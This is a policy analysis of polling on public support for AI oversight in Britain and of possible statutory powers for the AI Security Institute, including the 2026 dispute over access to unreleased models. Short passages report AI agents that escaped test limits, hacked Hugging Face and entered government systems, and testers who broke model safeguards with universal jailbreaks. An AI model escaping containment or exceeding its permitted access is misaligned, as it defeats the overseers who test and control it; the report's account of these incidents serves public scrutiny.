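Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads out (acquiescence). Suppose a fifth of respondents would agree with anything, and the rest prefer government testing of AI to leaving it to companies by 60% to 40%. A pollster who asks whether the government should test AI will find 68% in agreement (the 20%, plus 60% of the remaining 80%). If the pollster asks instead whether testing should be left to companies, 52% will agree, so each side could publish a poll showing a majority for its position.

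Deltapoll's question about independent experts had this agree-or-disagree form, so its 76% is probably somewhat too high. ControlAI's respondents supported every measure in its summary, which could also be a sign of acquiescence, but they evidently distinguished between the measures. Support varied from 60% to 87%, whereas acquiescence should raise all the answers by roughly the same amount.

A forced choice avoids acquiescence because nobody can agree with both statements, but the result then depends on how attractive the alternative is. In both of Diffusion's pairs, anyone who rejected government action had to say that they would trust AI companies. According to TIME, only 9% of respondents in the YouGov poll for ControlAI trusted technology chief executives to act in the public interest when discussing AI regulation, close to the 10% who chose the companies' side in Diffusion's survey.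 The large majorities for laws and powers may therefore reflect dislike of the companies as much as enthusiasm for the government.

Neither statement described what Britain does, either. AISI tests models with the companies' agreement, so the companies are not left to manage safety by themselves. Respondents who thought this arrangement sensible could not say so, and would probably have picked government powers as the closer option. Stone takes the result to mean that just 10% of the public supports a voluntary approach, but it shows only that 10% support trusting the companies. We don't know how many would be content with government testing by agreement.

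In the same survey, people chose between two statements about health records held by the National Health Service (NHS). One would bar the NHS from sharing records with private companies to train AI, even in anonymised form. The other would allow it to share anonymised data with trusted researchers and companies to develop new treatments. People opposed sharing by 48% to 41%. They do not automatically favour restriction, and it may have only a narrow lead when the alternative offers a concrete benefit.

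Pollsters can also shape opinion by explaining what a body is for. Deltapoll told its respondents that the proposed institute would test whether powerful AI was safe. No such institute existed yet, so they were judging an attractive idea. Diffusion gave its respondents only AISI's name, and 19% were favourable. Many people who liked the idea in 2023 may never have learned that the government carried it out, so the fall from 62% to 19% over two years doesn't mean that Britons became disillusioned with AISI.

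The Ada Lovelace Institute's question about stopping harmful products encouraged agreement in a different way, by describing the product as already "deemed" to pose a risk of serious harm. People who accept that premise have little obvious reason to object to stopping the product, and 88% thought the power important. In practice, the difficult part is judging whether a product poses such a risk. A regulator might ban something harmless or miss something dangerous, so a question about trust should measure whether people would rely on its decision.

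Few of these questions mentioned any drawback, and those that did usually mentioned slower development. Gallup found that 80% of Americans wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred speed with fewer rules. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's poll of September 2025, 89% of British adults put safety ahead of speed when asked a similar question. These questions are better than ones that mention no drawback, but for people who think AI is already moving too fast, slower development is closer to a benefit than a drawback. That group included 65% of Diffusion's respondents and 64% of Americans in a poll covered by Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

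Polls would test support for compulsory testing better if they named something people value and might have to give up for it. Most Americans, for example, want their country to stay ahead in AI. In the Gallup survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and 69% of Quinnipiac's respondents thought it important to stay ahead of China. Claims Journal notes that it is unclear how people would rank that competition against safety. A British pollster could ask whether people would still want compulsory testing if it meant that new AI tools reached British hospitals a year late. Support might well hold, but the present polls don't show whether it would.

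Voters also give AI low priority. When Diffusion asked which issues mattered most, 29% named the cost of living and 23% immigration, while AI was in the low single digits. People can hold firm views on things they rarely think about, but respondents give up nothing by stating this preference and the issue decides few votes, so support may be weaker than the 85% figure suggests.

### Sponsors and samples

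Nearly every sponsor of these polls had a position on AI policy. ControlAI campaigns for the measures its poll covered. The Ada Lovelace Institute argues for binding regulation, and Stone for an independent regulator. The British government published Deltapoll's results on 27 October 2023, six days before it launched the kind of institute the survey had asked about. Clients usually decide what a poll asks and which results to promote, although a reputable polling company will not invent answers for them.

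One way to check for this is to look at polls from sponsors with other aims. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, mainly wants Britain to use AI more. *What the UK Thinks About AI* (Gilbert and Zandermann, 2025), its report with the pollster Ipsos, is concerned with "building public trust to accelerate adoption". Even so, Stone reports that most of its 3,727 respondents thought the government, rather than companies, should be primarily responsible for making sure AI is safe. The Special Competitive Studies Project wants America to win a technological race, and its survey found 80% in favour of keeping safety rules at the expense of speed. Campaigners therefore did not create the demand for oversight, though their polls may overstate it.

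The Tony Blair Institute's survey is also useful because Ipsos used a probability panel, for which a pollster selects people at random, typically from a list of addresses, and invites them to join. Gallup recruits its American panel at random as well. YouGov, which did the fieldwork for ControlAI and Diffusion, relies mostly on volunteers. This is much cheaper, but volunteers may differ from other people in ways that the pollster hasn't measured and so cannot correct by weighting. For example, they may be more comfortable with technology than neighbours of the same age and education. Probability panels have a milder form of the same problem, since many people they invite decline.

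Online panels may include too few people like the Disengaged Traditionalists in Diffusion's survey, few of whom have ever used an AI tool. If so, the panels slightly understate support for strong laws, which 90% of that group wanted, compared with 69% of the Market Optimists, who are enthusiastic about AI. An error of this kind could not plausibly overturn a result of 85% to 10%, but sampling matters more when opinion is close, as it is on NHS data.

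Small differences between polls deserve little weight. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a September 2026 survey in which half of voters said that AI was moving too fast. Three weeks later, Fortune reported 64% among all adults. These figures are not good evidence of a 14-point swing, because one poll covered voters and the other covered all adults.

### Wanting powers without trusting whoever holds them

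Polls show that most people in Britain and America want someone other than AI companies to check advanced AI, and want those checks backed by law. This finding holds for agree-or-disagree and forced-choice questions, for probability and opt-in panels, and for polls whose sponsors have different aims. There is less evidence that people want AISI in particular to have new powers, and most of it comes from one campaign group's poll.

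These findings concern policy and don't show whether people would trust a body that had the powers. People can easily support a power without trusting the body that holds it. A taxpayer may want the tax authority to be able to inspect large companies' accounts, because the companies might cheat and no other body is in a position to check. The same taxpayer may still suspect the authority of going easy on those companies.

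Diffusion's respondents often seem to have reasoned like this. While 78% chose government powers to investigate, audit and halt risky systems, 80% had little or no trust in the government's ability to control AI. At least 58% (78 plus 80, minus 100) must therefore have wanted the government to have these powers despite doubting its ability to control AI.

The contrast is sharper when Stone divides people by their attitudes to AI.

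| Group | Prefer strong laws to trusting companies | Trust the government to control AI |
|---|---|---|
| Alarmed Populists | 96% | 3% |
| Pragmatic Sceptics | 94% | 10% |
| Disengaged Traditionalists | 90% | 10% |
| Hopeful Regulators | 74% | 38% |
| Uncertain Middle | 73% | 17% |
| Market Optimists | 69% | 41% |

The three groups that most want laws have the least faith in the government. The Market Optimists want laws least and have the most faith in it. This suggests that support for powers is not a sign of trust in whoever would hold them.

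One of Stone's focus-group participants, a policy researcher, said she held both views because "we need rules, the only entity that can make rules is government". She concluded that people had to demand a government capable of making them. A retiree in another group said the government could not regulate anything on its own, but should bring in experts and give them the power to act.

Those who think that powers create trust could reply that Diffusion asked whether people trusted the government "to be able to control AI", which a government without the necessary powers cannot do. If some respondents distrusted it for that reason, new laws could lead them to trust it. The table cannot rule this out, because it describes opinion before any such law existed, when nobody had seen a British institute use powers of this kind. But it does rule out treating the 85% or the 78% as people who already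 trust the state to act on their behalf.

The Ada Lovelace Institute asked the question that comes nearest to linking law with trust, and 72% said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. NatCen summarises this as "support" for laws, and Stone cites it as support for regulation, but comfort is more interesting than support because it concerns how people expect to feel once the law is in place. However, people are often wrong about how they will react to a change. The question also concerned their feelings about AI, not about the institute that tests the models. In the same survey, 65% said that procedures for appealing against a decision made by AI would make them more comfortable, but a person who gained that right might use AI more happily without having any opinion of the institute.

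## Legal powers, and how they differ from legal status

One common proposal for a law that would make people more comfortable with AI is to make AISI a "statutory body". Parallel Parliament's *Establish the AI Security Institute as a statutory body* (2025) records a petition asking for this. The petitioners wanted AISI to have legal authority to evaluate new models before release and block dangerous ones, and they thought this would also protect its "impartiality and longevity". But great power doesn't guarantee that a body will be impartial, and a body doesn't need power to last for decades.

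### What "statutory body" can mean

Strictly, a statutory body is one that an act of Parliament establishes. People also use the phrase to mean that the law protects a body's independence, that the body has powers over companies, or that it actually uses those powers. Other British public bodies show that a body can have some of these features without the rest.

Ministers set up AISI by their own decision and could close it the same way. If an act had established it, they would need Parliament's agreement to close it, but nothing else would necessarily change. For example, the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 requires Britain to have an Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, but ministers choose its members and it cannot give orders to any company. The act protected the council's existence, but it did not stop the Home Secretary, Alan Johnson, from dismissing its chair, David Nutt, in October 2009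 after Nutt had publicly criticised the government's drugs policy.

An act can protect a body's independence without giving it any power over companies. A 2011 act gave the Office for Budget Responsibility, which publishes the government's official economic forecasts, "complete discretion" over how it produces them. Ministers therefore can't tell it what to forecast, but it can't give orders to companies. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends a similar position for AISI, arguing that becoming a regulator would threaten its status as a "trusted, independent technical body". This is plausible for AI companies' trust, since they might show less to a body that could punish them. It is harder to see why citizens would trust AISI less if it became a regulator.

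The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) exercises legal powers but has very little legal existence of its own. It is part of the Department of Health and Social Care, and its staff license medicines using a power that belongs to ministers. Companies need the agency's approval to put a new medicine on the market, so AISI could likewise gain strong powers without leaving the Cabinet Office.

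A body may have a power it does not use. The Online Safety Act 2023 allows Ofcom, the communications regulator, to make messaging services scan private messages for images of child abuse, using technology that meets an approved standard. Shortly before the act passed, ministers said Ofcom would do this only where it was technically feasible, and no approved technology existed. Conversely, a minister with suitable powers could act on AISI's evidence even if AISI had no powers of its own.

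Legal powers would mainly affect how capable people think AISI is, while protection from ministerial interference could give them more reason to trust its integrity.

### From asking questions to prosecuting

The mildest legal power Parliament could give AISI over AI developers would be a power to demand information. Developers would have to answer written questions by a deadline, so AISI could require a company to share the results of the company's own safety tests. The Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, can already do this by sending an "information notice". An organisation that objects can appeal to a tribunal, and normally need not answer until the appeal is over. It can also give a narrow answer to a poorly targeted question. Even a full and honest answer would leave AISI relying on tests that the company had designed and run, and Sunak founded AISI to end that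 reliance.

If AISI had the power to require access to a model, it could run its own tests. The law would have to define "access" carefully, because a company could otherwise technically comply by offering a slow connection for two days, or a version of the model that differs from the one it plans to sell. Testers may also need a version without safeguards, to find out what the model could do if somebody broke them. The nearest British equivalent is Ofcom's power under the Online Safety Act to require a platform to let it watch remotely, in real time, while the platform's algorithms run or the company carries out a test.

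A power to inspect would let officials look for things that a company had not offered to show them. Inspectors from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) can enter a workplace at any reasonable time without a warrant, question staff, and have dangerous-looking machines dismantled or tested. Weaker inspection powers give a company time to prepare. On 19 March 2018 the Information Commissioner announced that she would apply for a warrant to search the offices of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy suspected of misusing Facebook data, but she did not get one until 23 March. Parliament strengthened her inspection powers later that year. Inspecting an AI developer is also difficult because the evidence may be on a computer in another country.

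Incident reporting would require companies to tell AISI about serious incidents without being asked. The law would define a serious incident and set a deadline for reporting it. Employers must report certain "dangerous occurrences" to HSE, such as the collapse of a crane, even if nobody is hurt. Drug companies must report a serious suspected side effect to the MHRA within 15 days of learning of it. Companies that resist usually do so quietly, by deciding that an event falls just outside the definition or by not reporting it. HSE estimates that employers report only about half of the non-fatal injuries they should.

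Britain has no such duty for frontier AI. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister to ask what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

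Conditions go further, because a company must meet them before it is allowed to act. A drug company cannot market a new medicine until it has satisfied the MHRA that the medicine is safe and effective, and the agency can require more safety studies afterwards. An equivalent AI law would forbid a developer from releasing a frontier model until it had met set requirements, which could include a test by AISI. AISI could do little with this power at first, because somebody would have to write the requirements. A company that disliked them could challenge them in court or decide not to sell in Britain.

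An HSE inspector who believes that an activity carries a risk of serious personal injury can halt it immediately with a prohibition notice. The notice stays in force during any appeal by the employer unless the tribunal suspends it. With a similar power, AISI could halt a model that runs on its developer's computers, because the developer can switch it off. It could not recall an open-weight model, whose developer has published the numerical values that make it work, because anyone may already have a copy.

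Fines and prosecution punish a company after a breach, and they are also used to enforce every other power. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, for breaches of the Online Safety Act. HSE can prosecute companies and individuals, and courts can imprison individuals. But companies often have time to contest a penalty. In July 2019 the Information Commissioner announced that she intended to fine British Airways £183 million for failing to protect customers' data. The airline contested this, and in October 2020 the Commissioner fined it £20 million.

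### What the Commons committee found missing

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) is the fullest parliamentary account of what British law on frontier AI lacks. The Commons committee published it on 18 November 2026, five weeks after a hearing with former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, representatives of four large AI companies, and AISI. The committee praises AISI's "invaluable work" but says that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

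The report identifies ten gaps. The right-hand column of the table suggests what kind of law could fill each one.

| Gap the committee identified | Kind of law that could fill it |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harms and risks | Thresholds set by ministers or Parliament |
| No statutory power over model access | Power to require access |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Power to audit, or a duty to hire outside auditors |
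| Weak controls on training, containment and use inside the company | Conditions on developers |
| No proof of safety before release | Conditions on release |
| No mandatory incident reporting | Duty to report |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | Power to halt |
| Weak safeguards for irreversible release | Conditions on publishing open-weight models |
| Inadequate liability and redress | Rights for people harmed by AI |
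| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Rights for employees |

Even if AISI received new powers over access, audits, incident reports and halting deployment, most of the other gaps would remain. The missing definition of acceptable risk is especially important, because a power to halt dangerous models is hard to use if nobody has decided how much risk is acceptable. An official who stopped a model without an agreed threshold would be setting one alone, and the company's lawyers would object to that.

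The committee says that decisions about which risks society should accept must rest with "Government, accountable to Parliament", informed by research, and not with AISI. This suggests that AISI should measure the danger and ministers should decide what to tolerate. It leaves open who should have the power to order a company to hand over a model. AISI could hold that power and remain a testing body, since requiring access is a way of gathering evidence. A power to halt releases would be a bigger change, because AISI would then have to defend its own verdicts in court.

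New powers are only part of what the committee thinks may be necessary. It lists five approaches: targeted laws against known risks, a general duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. A general duty would work differently from the powers above. HSE, for example, enforces a duty on employers to keep workers safe so far as is reasonably practicable. Employers have to work out how, so HSE does not need a separate rule for every machine. This is an advantage for a technology that changes as fast as AI, although companies would complain that they couldn't know in advance what the duty required.

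Trust is central to the committee's case. The committee argues that Britain will benefit from AI only if people and businesses trust it enough to adopt it. It says that incidents in which AI agents escaped tests and entered government systems have damaged that trust, so maximising trust depends on managing the risks. This argument concerns trust in AI, and it could be correct even if hardly anyone had heard of AISI, just as many people take medicines with confidence but could not name the MHRA. Some of the proposed laws might also reduce trust at first. Compulsory incident reporting, for example, could reveal failures that companies now keep to themselves.

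### Rival proposals

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) starts from harms that have little to do with AISI's work, such as biased profiling of prisoners and unfair discipline of workers. The committee of MPs and peers found that many regulators deal with some of these harms but no single body coordinates them, and that developers have too much freedom to pass legal liability to the organisations that use their systems. Its chair, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, called for a single AI regulator with "the teeth to ensure enforcement" in the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). A regulator with such a wide remit would probably spend most of its time on how people use AI, whereas AISI studies what the most advanced models can do.

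A week earlier, on 8 September, Sobel had presented the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill to the Commons. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to support it, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The government declined, although *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that it was considering narrower measures on national security. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* points out that bills from backbench MPs very rarely become law. This one is still useful because its drafters had to decide exactly who would hold each power.

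The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which ControlAI drafted and published, defines a superintelligence as an AI system that could seriously damage national security because it can overcome or evade the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Anyone who built one deliberately or recklessly could go to prison for life. A company could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, plus further daily fines if it carried on.

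The draft also covers earlier steps towards superintelligence. Major suppliers of computing power would have to record their customers' identities. Developers would have to take precautions against making their models better at hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money or developing dangerous technology. Automated AI research, in which AI systems choose much of the direction of the work without a person approving each stage, would be a crime. That might affect existing work. In a letter that Burnham read to MPs in November, AISI said that companies were already using AI to build their next models (quoted in Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

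All the enforcement powers in the draft belong to the Home Secretary. Inspectors could enter the premises of a company that had duties under the act or was under suspicion, and test its AI systems. They could bar the company from watching or recording the tests, which would stop it from training a model on the questions. The Home Secretary could suspend work that seemed to break the law and risked contributing to superintelligence. If a model's dangerous skills were approaching a level that threatened national security, the Home Secretary could also halt work on it for six months at a time, even if its developer had broken no rule.

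The draft never mentions AISI. The Home Secretary could delegate enforcement to a public authority but would remain responsible for what it did, so whoever enforced the rules would have strong powers but no legal independence. Citizens would learn little from the inspections, because the Home Secretary could release only "high-level or aggregated conclusions" from a test. There is a good reason for this secrecy, but people would have to rely on a minister's word that a model was safe.

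In an earlier briefing, ControlAI proposed making AISI itself an independent regulator "under" DSIT, its department at the time, but the proposal did not explain how a body under a department would be independent of it. The group also worked with Sobel on its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, a proposed change to a cyber security bill that would let a minister shut down British data centres in an AI emergency. That power would not help the minister see an emergency coming, so it would work only alongside a body that was already monitoring the models.

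Burnham set out four principles on 30 November. They include having developers report incidents quickly and having independent experts, "potentially embedded within the AI labs", check how developers manage risks. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, said the principles echoed the committee's report. Burnham offered them as the start of an international conversation, so they do not yet give anyone the power to make companies follow them.

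### When a company refuses a test

Imagine that an American company with a London office and many British customers plans to release a new model in three weeks. AISI asks to test it, and the company refuses. The table shows what AISI could do if it had only the power named in each row.

| Power | What AISI could do | What the company could still do |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ask again, tell ministers, publish the refusal | Release the model on schedule |
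| Demand information | Order it to hand over its own test results | Appeal until after the release |
| Require access | Order it to provide the model | Provide a limited version at the last minute |
| Inspect | Visit the London office and question staff | Keep the model where London staff cannot reach it |
| Require incident reports | Learn of any serious failure in internal testing | Decide that nothing reportable had happened |
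| Impose conditions | Forbid a British release until it had finished testing | Release the model everywhere else |
| Halt | Order the company to withdraw the model from Britain | Challenge the order in court |
| Fine or prosecute | Seek a penalty for breaking the law | Contest the penalty, or treat it as a cost |

The top row is close to what happened after the Bletchley summit. In 2024 a committee of MPs found that the AI Safety Institute (AISI) had been unable to test some developers' models before release. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that the committee wanted the next government to identify any developers that had refused. If a developer refused, AISI could still test the model after its release, as any customer could, but by then the public would have it too.

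Conditions on release bring the biggest change in the table. Under a power to demand information or access, the company benefits from delay, because every week of argument brings the launch closer. If the company needs a completed test before it can launch, each week of argument costs it sales, which gives it a strong reason to cooperate. The same rule would put pressure on AISI, which would have to test quickly or be blamed for delaying a useful product.

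A power to halt a model's release has a weakness when the company refuses to let AISI test the model. AISI would normally have to show that the model was dangerous, which it could not do without testing it. Unless the law treated the refusal as a reason to stop the release, the company could protect itself by revealing as little as possible. Medicines law avoids this problem by requiring drug companies to submit evidence before they can get a licence.

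A company's nationality has mattered little so far. Parliament can make rules for any company that serves British users, as it did in the Online Safety Act, so the business committee goes too far in describing the American and Chinese firms behind most advanced models as beyond Britain's "jurisdictional reach". Enforcing those rules is easier when a company has staff, money or customers in Britain. The largest American developers have all three, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

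Enforcement is much harder against a company with no office or assets in Britain. In May 2022 the Information Commissioner fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, more than £7.5 million for collecting images of people in the UK. A tribunal overturned the fine in October 2023, ruling that the commissioner lacked jurisdiction, and a higher tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025. Establishing that British law applied therefore took more than three years. Ofcom fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 in October 2025 for ignoring its requests for information. 4chan's lawyer said the site would not pay, and it had already sued Ofcom in an American court.

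In such cases, Ofcom can also ask a court to make internet providers block a website. Similar orders could cut off British access to an AI model, but they would protect people only from harms that come from using it in Britain. A criminal overseas could still use the model to attack a British hospital. Blocking a popular model would also hurt the British businesses that relied on it, so ministers might hesitate, and a company that expected this would have less reason to obey.

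ControlAI's draft Bill would not solve this, because it creates no offence for activities carried out wholly outside the UK. A company that trained a model in Texas and ran it from American data centres could probably refuse a British inspection without committing a crime. The US government would be better placed to act. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a bill that would let the US Secretary of Homeland Security order the shutdown of an AI system that could cause catastrophic harm. A foreign government can also ask its companies to keep their models from British testers, as the White House reportedly did in September 2026.

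For these reasons, supporters of domestic powers often call for a treaty as well. The draft Bill would oblige ministers to seek one, and a guest commentary for RUSI, a defence and security think tank, argues that Britain should ban superintelligence at home and then build a coalition of states to prohibit it everywhere. Until a treaty exists, British powers will work best on companies that want to do business in Britain. They would make almost no difference to a Chinese developer that had no British office and published its model openly. Even with new powers, AISI would have to wait for the release and then download the model.

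## Working without legal powers: the British institute since 2023

By the end of 2025, AISI had evaluated more than 30 advanced AI models, although it could not force any company to provide access to one. Some were open models, but it needed the developer's consent to evaluate unreleased ones, and the leading companies gave that consent more readily over time. In September 2026 the White House intervened, and AISI lost access to new American models.

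### Why companies cooperate

A company that lets AISI test an unreleased model risks a leak, a delay or an embarrassing finding. In return it gets expert criticism. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech he gave as AI minister, Narayan (2026) said AISI had over a hundred technical staff. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with drawing top technical people into government despite paying less than private companies. Many of the staff used to work for AI developers, so they know where to look for weaknesses, but they can also leave. In *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, Butcher (2026) quotes Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, warning that AI companies could not stop a hostile state from stealing their models.

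Companies return to the institute for more testing if its criticism is useful. In September 2025 OpenAI wrote that AISI had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports on its safeguards against people using its products to make biological weapons. OpenAI had given the testers prototypes of its safeguards and versions of its models with protections removed. The same month, Anthropic wrote that British and American government testers had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request. Anthropic had redesigned part of its defences as a result. Both companies benefit from looking well tested, but their accounts are better evidence than praise would be, because they describe particular faults and what the companies did about them.

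AISI has published some of this work. In November 2024 it and its American counterpart reported on their first joint pre-release test, of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The testers got past the model's safeguards in most cases using methods that were already public. A month later the two institutes reported that OpenAI's o1 had solved cryptography problems that no earlier model in their comparison could. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 said that AISI's staff had found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. But the time they needed to find one for biological misuse rose from ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. Some developers' defences were evidently improving, though AISI can't claim all the credit, since the companies were working on them too.

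AISI also gives away Inspect, the software it wrote for running evaluations. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators now use it, and they think it could become the industry standard. If it did, AISI would influence how others test models without having any authority over them.

Private evaluators can hire good programmers, but they can't easily get classified information, such as which steps in making a chemical weapon defeat most amateurs. AISI can draw on such information through its links with defence and intelligence agencies, including the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). American companies have less reason to value this access, because their own government has similar classified information and its own testing body.

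The British government formalised some of these relationships in 2025, when it signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December. The memoranda provide for cooperation with AISI, but none is legally binding. They save the two sides from having to negotiate again for each model and make a later withdrawal more awkward, though they do not prevent it.

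Going without a test is most awkward for a company that wants a reputation for care. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that Anthropic, which he runs, has tried "to make safety something on which AI companies compete". A company that competes on safety benefits if it can say that a government laboratory has examined its model. The motive is weaker for a company that doesn't sell itself as careful, and it works only if AISI is willing to say when a test hasn't happened, or journalists find out.

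These incentives took time to work. In April 2024 Politico reported that Google DeepMind was the only leading company to have given AISI anything like pre-deployment access. In May 2026 Narayan told MPs that AISI was one of the few laboratories in the world to have worked with all the frontier companies before they released their models.

### The law that Labour promised

Labour's manifesto for the 2024 election promised "binding regulation" of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. In the King's Speech setting out its plans that July, the new government said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", and it listed no bill on AI. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that a future law would make companies' voluntary testing commitments binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body, whose day-to-day decisions ministers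 do not direct. Two years later, ministers had still not introduced the bill.

In July 2025, a Member of Parliament again asked whether the technology secretary planned to give AISI statutory powers. The reply by Feryal Clark, a junior minister, did not mention AISI (*AI Security Institute*, Clark 2025). Clark wrote that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems "at the point of use". Under this approach, the medicines regulator would deal with AI in medical devices and the financial regulator with AI in banks.

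In October a peer asked in the House of Lords about "binding regulatory functions". Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, described the institute as a body committed to "rigorous, scientific research" into serious risks. Neither minister said yes or no. Both said that existing regulators should oversee "most" AI systems, which left room for a different approach to the few that AISI tests. Regulation at the point of use suits a biased recruitment tool, but it is a poor fit for a frontier model whose hacking skills are dangerous whoever uses it, and which may do damage inside the developer's premises before it is released.

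MPs were blunter in May 2026, in an exchange transcribed by Westminster Brief. One asked whether voluntary commitments through AISI were still enough. Narayan pointed to existing regulation and to new powers over illegal content from chatbots, and said there were "some voluntary requirements on top of that". When the Liberal Democrat spokesperson asked where the AI Bill was, Narayan replied that the government had delivered 75% of its AI action plan, which is mainly about growth and adoption.

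In the same exchange, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds said that AISI's analysis had not prevented Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, from producing more than 3 million sexualised images. She asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach. Her example is weaker than it sounds, because AISI concentrates on other dangers and the images spread on X even though Ofcom already had legal powers over the platform.

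### The access dispute of September 2026

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, and offered it only to approved American organisations. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), which draws on the *Financial Times*, reports that Anthropic had never before bypassed the institute (AISI) when releasing a model. American testers got access. OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra, which it released on 3 September.

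The first public explanations gave little detail. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that it was working with the US government to extend access to more "domestic and international partners". The Cabinet Office said that AISI "continues to collaborate closely" with companies including Anthropic. This was true of the relationship in general but did not explain why AISI had no access to this model.

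On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI access to new models until American agencies had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior official told Politico that the aim was to ensure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. The official added that the companies were American and that this was "our policy with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI to Bloomberg. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, publicly acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model.

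It is less clear which other models the request affected. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, identifies them as Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the two companies had launched on 22 September, but neither company confirmed that these were the models. If Kelly is right, they were already on sale when the public learned of the request, so AISI could test them as a customer but had lost the chance to find a weakness before anyone could exploit it.

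The official's description of a standing policy also seems to conflict with AISI's testing of Astra at the start of the month. American agencies may have finished with Astra by then, since the policy was only that they test first. Nobody has published the date of the request, so the White House may instead have made it after Astra's release. But that would not explain Anthropic's earlier decision on Mythos 5.1. The *Financial Times* described the company as declining to submit the model, while later reports attributed the decision to the White House.

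On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the White House had reversed its position. According to Butcher's summary of the report, Narayan had lobbied behind the scenes and AISI had regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) notes that the White House and the two companies did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about it. But on 12 October the British government confirmed, without naming the models, that AISI was evaluating the latest generation after work with developers and the US government.

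The interruption probably lasted longer than the usual figure of 17 days, which is the time between the Politico and *Telegraph* reports. By the time of the *Telegraph*'s story, 40 days had passed since Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without AISI, and the models released on 22 September had been public for 19 days.

AISI regained access through diplomacy, the only means it had. The White House had also only made a request, but its requests carry more weight than AISI's. Kelly (2026) notes in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that in June the US government had used export restrictions to cut foreign users off from two of Anthropic's models. A company therefore knew what might follow if it refused the White House, but had no such reason to worry about refusing AISI.

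### The measures of 12 October

Ministers announced a package of measures on the day they confirmed that testing had resumed. In his speech, Narayan said, "We will legislate wherever necessary," and told companies not to release systems whose risks they could not control. The measures were more tentative than the speech. The table summarises them, based on the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

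| Measure | Status when announced | What it gave AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating the latest models | Under way | Renewed access, by agreement |
| Planning for incidents caused by AI agents | Under way | A role alongside the NCSC |
| Reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses | For consideration | Nothing yet |
| Stronger protection for essential services in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | For exploration | Nothing yet |
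| Support for checking developers' claims about their systems | Details within months | Nothing specific |
| Using AI to find weaknesses in government systems | Extending two pilots | No new authority |

The package therefore gave AISI more work but no way to make companies cooperate. It did not require developers to supply models, set a deadline for supplying them or penalise refusal.

The cyber security bill could eventually produce useful information, but mostly from organisations other than AI developers. It covers essential services such as hospitals and water companies, along with data centres and firms that manage other organisations' computers. A hospital attacked by an AI agent might have to report the attack, but that is different from requiring the agent's developer to report that the same model had misbehaved in testing a month earlier.

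Narayan compared the moment to 1833, when Britain created a factory inspectorate of four people. He said Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in the mills, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. He concluded that government needs expert institutions as well as laws. This is a good argument for having AISI, but an odd one for leaving it without legal powers, since the 1833 act allowed the inspectors to enter mills and make binding rules.

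### The directors' letter

AISI's influence inside government was much stronger than its hold over companies. On 29 November 2026 its directors sent the prime minister the four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Burnham read two passages from it to a committee of senior MPs the next day and had the letter published that afternoon.

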